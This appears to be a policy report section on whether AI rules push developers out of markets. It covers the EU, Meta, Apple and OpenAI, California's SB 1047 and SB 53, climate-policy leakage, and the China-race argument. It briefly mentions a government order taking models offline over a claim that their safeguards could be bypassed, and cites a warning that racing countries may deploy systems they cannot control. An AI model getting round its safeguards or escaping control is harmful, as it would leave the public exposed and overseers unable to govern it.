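Markeviciute (2026) writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the rules are "stalling AI adoption", but GovAI measured launches, not how many people or businesses use AI. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, drew a more modest conclusion and asked policymakers to consider possible delays when they design AI rules.

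### Products that companies withheld

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a version of its Llama model that could handle images, video and audio, "but not in the EU". It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, specifically data protection law, according to a SpaceWar news report. Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, even though Britain has a similar law, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. When the models came out that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that others had built with the models.

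Meta gave Llama away, so it lost little direct income by withholding it. This may partly explain why Meta delayed or withheld releases much more often than its rivals, which sell access to their models. Meta's AI assistant, which helps keep people on its profitable social networks, did reach the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch.

Apple is not a frontier developer, but it made a similar choice in June 2026 when it said its improved Siri assistant would arrive late in the EU. The obstacle was the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to let rival products work with its own. Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, and the Commission refused. PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying the decision to withhold Siri was "Apple's and Apple's only".

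Apple's "Europe" segment, which also includes India, the Middle East and Africa, provides nearly 27% of its sales. The company risked only a small part of this income, because it kept selling iPhones without the new Siri. A regulator with a large market can therefore expect companies to stay, but can't assume they will offer every product.

In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT entirely from Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, once it had met enough of the authority's demands. By then it had added privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

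The most drastic withdrawal of AI models from Europe so far resulted from a US government order. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (CEPS, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's public release. The government cited a claim that the models' safeguards could be bypassed. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does.

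### Threats to leave Europe

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operations" in Europe if it couldn't. The EU commissioner Thierry Breton then told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after his first statement, Altman wrote that the company had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

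OpenAI supported some regulation at the time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that that year the company publicly called for governments to license powerful models.

OpenAI stayed in Europe. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports that on 11 July 2025 the company announced it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, the second leading AI company to do so, after Mistral. OpenAI's announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, describes EU countries as among the company's top markets for subscribers, which is reason enough to doubt that OpenAI would have left.

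A company can gain from threatening to leave a market even if it stays. Altman had said he'd heard that the EU would soften the draft. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied for changes and that some appeared in the text the European Parliament approved. Nobody can tell how much the threat contributed, but a regulator that looks only at whether companies leave will miss this kind of influence.

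### Staying without complying fully

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). Google signed, although it expressed a milder version of the same concern in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, saying that the Act and the Code could slow AI development and use in Europe.

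The Code is voluntary, so Meta broke no law by refusing to sign it, but the company remained bound by the Act. Meta also kept selling in Europe, and had still not signed by October 2026. That month it released an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, through several platforms, including the Dutch company Nebius, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

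The AI Act may also affect which models companies make open. It exempts providers of genuinely free and open models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but not those of its stronger model, Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026) says in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the exemption rewards this split. But Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company keeps its best models closed for security and performance reasons. Meta can also charge for a closed model, so it might have made the same choice without the Act.

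Some companies have stayed in the EU without meeting all their legal duties. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of each general-purpose model's training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had assessed 39 summaries and listed another 20 as missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned a data source that features in the current lawsuits over AI training.

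A summary takes little work to write, but publishing it could help copyright owners sue, which may cost the developer much more than the paperwork. A developer that doubts the Commission will fine it therefore has good reason to wait.

### Predictions of an exodus from California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and made it easier for the state to sue them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving its head office. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so Kwon's prediction was never tested.

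SB 53, the lighter law that Newsom signed a year later, came into force in January 2026. Anthropic had supported it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta still have their headquarters in California, but this is weak evidence that they would stay under a stricter law, because complying with SB 53 costs far less than moving thousands of employees.

New York's law has not yet taken effect. Frontier developers also do less of their work in New York and Illinois than in California, so neither state's law puts much development at risk.

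Companies and their investors have fought state rules in other ways. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data. Earlier that year, technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to promote a single national standard. The fund's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. A campaign like this costs less than moving a large developer, and if it succeeds, it removes the rule for every developer.

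There is no well-known case of a developer moving frontier training to another state or country because of a safety rule, though this does not prove that it has never happened. GovAI counted late and missing releases, and did not study where companies train their models. A company can also choose a site for its next data centre without explaining why it rejected the others.

Companies already have other reasons to train models outside California. xAI, for example, built its main training site in 2024 in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where it could start quickly. When Elon Musk announced that year that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, he cited a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity. State laws can evidently influence where a company puts its headquarters, though this one did not concern AI.

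### Leakage and relocation in other industries

Economists have studied leakage for decades in climate policy, where strict rules in one country can push polluting production into another. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and this causes a 12-tonne rise elsewhere, the rate is 12%.

In 2012 Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford compared several economic models of rich countries cutting emissions on their own. The models gave leakage rates of 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%. A carbon charge on imports lowered the average to 8%.

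Studies of real policies give mixed results. In 2015, Aichele and Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon contained in their imports from countries without targets by about 8%. In 2019, Naegele and Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had caused leakage in manufacturing. But the EU gave the most exposed industries many of their permits free, which reduced their reason to move, so low leakage may partly reflect the leniency of the rule.

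The "pollution haven" theory predicts that companies will move dirty production to countries with weaker rules. Hanna estimated in 2010 that American clean air law led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness.

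An effect that is small on average can be large in one industry. In 2009 the United States began applying a limit on airborne lead that was a tenth of the old one, and most of the affected plants recycled car batteries. The rule applied only to plants in the United States, and trucks can carry used batteries over the border cheaply. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found that after the change, exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply and Mexican recycling plants increased production. They also found that babies born within two miles of those plants were less healthy than babies born slightly farther away.

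Data protection is a closer comparison with AI. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They estimated that the law reduced the number of EU deals by 17.6% and the average amount per deal by 39.6%, relative to the American trend. These are short-run effects, and they do not show that the lost investment went to American companies.

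Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps then fell by half. Some of those apps may have misused personal data, and the law was partly meant to remove such apps. The GDPR is also hardest on small companies, which can't spread the cost of lawyers over many customers. California's frontier law avoids much of this problem by exempting small companies from its heavier duties.

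If AI rules had a leakage rate of 12%, a rule that prevented 50 units of harm at home would cause 6 units elsewhere and still prevent 44 overall. But AI customers can switch suppliers much faster than a steel company can build a foreign plant, and a downloaded model costs nothing to transport, so climate leakage figures probably understate how easily AI customers would leave. They are a better guide to whether developers would move their training, because training is much harder to relocate.

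### The argument that restraint gives China the lead

Opponents of AI rules often argue that a country that restrains its own developers will fall behind China. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. Google told the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. Both companies had a commercial interest in lighter rules, though they could still be right.

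Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects the three assumptions he says it depends on: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that getting ahead without them makes a country safer.

The evidence against a lasting American lead is fairly strong. Abiri reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. This is only a rough measure of China's position. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but Meta and Mistral publish some too, and a Chinese company may keep its best model private.

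Abiri concludes that a temporary lead is not worth a permanent loss of safety. But a short lead is easy to lose, so the same figures support the developers' warning that even a modest delay could put China ahead. The two sides disagree mainly about how much harm a few months in second place would do.

The effect of a delay also depends on how much the follower relies on the leader. Chinese developers can learn from American products and research, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using the output of its models for training. If the leader slows down, a follower that copies will slow down too. The table starts from a four-month lead and shows how much would remain after a single delay:

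| Length of the delay | Follower does not slow down | Follower slows by half as much | Follower slows by the same amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month ahead | 2.5 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| 6 months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

If a rule made developers wait three months before every launch, their launches would stay three months behind the old schedule without falling further behind, because they could work on the next model during the wait. Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a new model in research would slow the work itself, so the lost time could build up with each generation. Each generation would lose less than the full wait, since researchers could continue with older models.

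American companies also choose to narrow their lead over China. Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and sees that as a good outcome, according to TechCentral.ie. By contrast, a safety test that delays a closed model by a month gives Chinese developers no technology.

Abiri argues that well-designed rules often help innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato supports the weaker claim that rules do little damage on average. The fall in European technology investment after the GDPR suggests the opposite of Abiri's view, at least in the short run. Abiri also credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. Tesla earned a lot of money by selling emission credits to other manufacturers, but both companies also benefited from subsidies.

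Some duties would hurt a country's competitive position much more than others. Requiring developers to protect their models' weights from theft would help the United States keep its lead, since a stolen model would give a rival years of work at once. The China objection applies best to rules like a long compulsory pause that binds only American developers.

On security, Abiri argues that dangerous capabilities spread no matter who develops them first. He expects that without rules, companies will release models that help criminals with cyberattacks and, later, terrorists with biological weapons. Eventually, countries racing each other may deploy systems they cannot control. He calls the result mutually assured deregulation because each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more exposed. He may be right about the shared danger, but one country's restraint removes only part of it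 if its rivals don't hold back too.

China requires AI services to conform to state ideology and exclude politically sensitive content, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. By March 2025 the national internet regulator had registered 346 generative AI services, so Chinese companies face checks before some public launches that American companies do not. *EADC* (2026), a study of how well language models follow Chinese and European law, describes China's approach as "inclusive and prudent", with different rules for different categories of AI, and the EU's as strict and based on risk.

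These rules weaken the claim that Chinese developers can do as they like, but they mostly concern the content that models generate for the public. Because the 2023 measures do not cover internal use, they would not slow a Chinese developer that automated its own research while American developers waited.

A rule that also bound Chinese developers would avoid most of the objection. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the American midterm elections, hoping a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade. Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the idea through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. China belongs to the last two. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said talks with the new Congress offered an opening but would take time.
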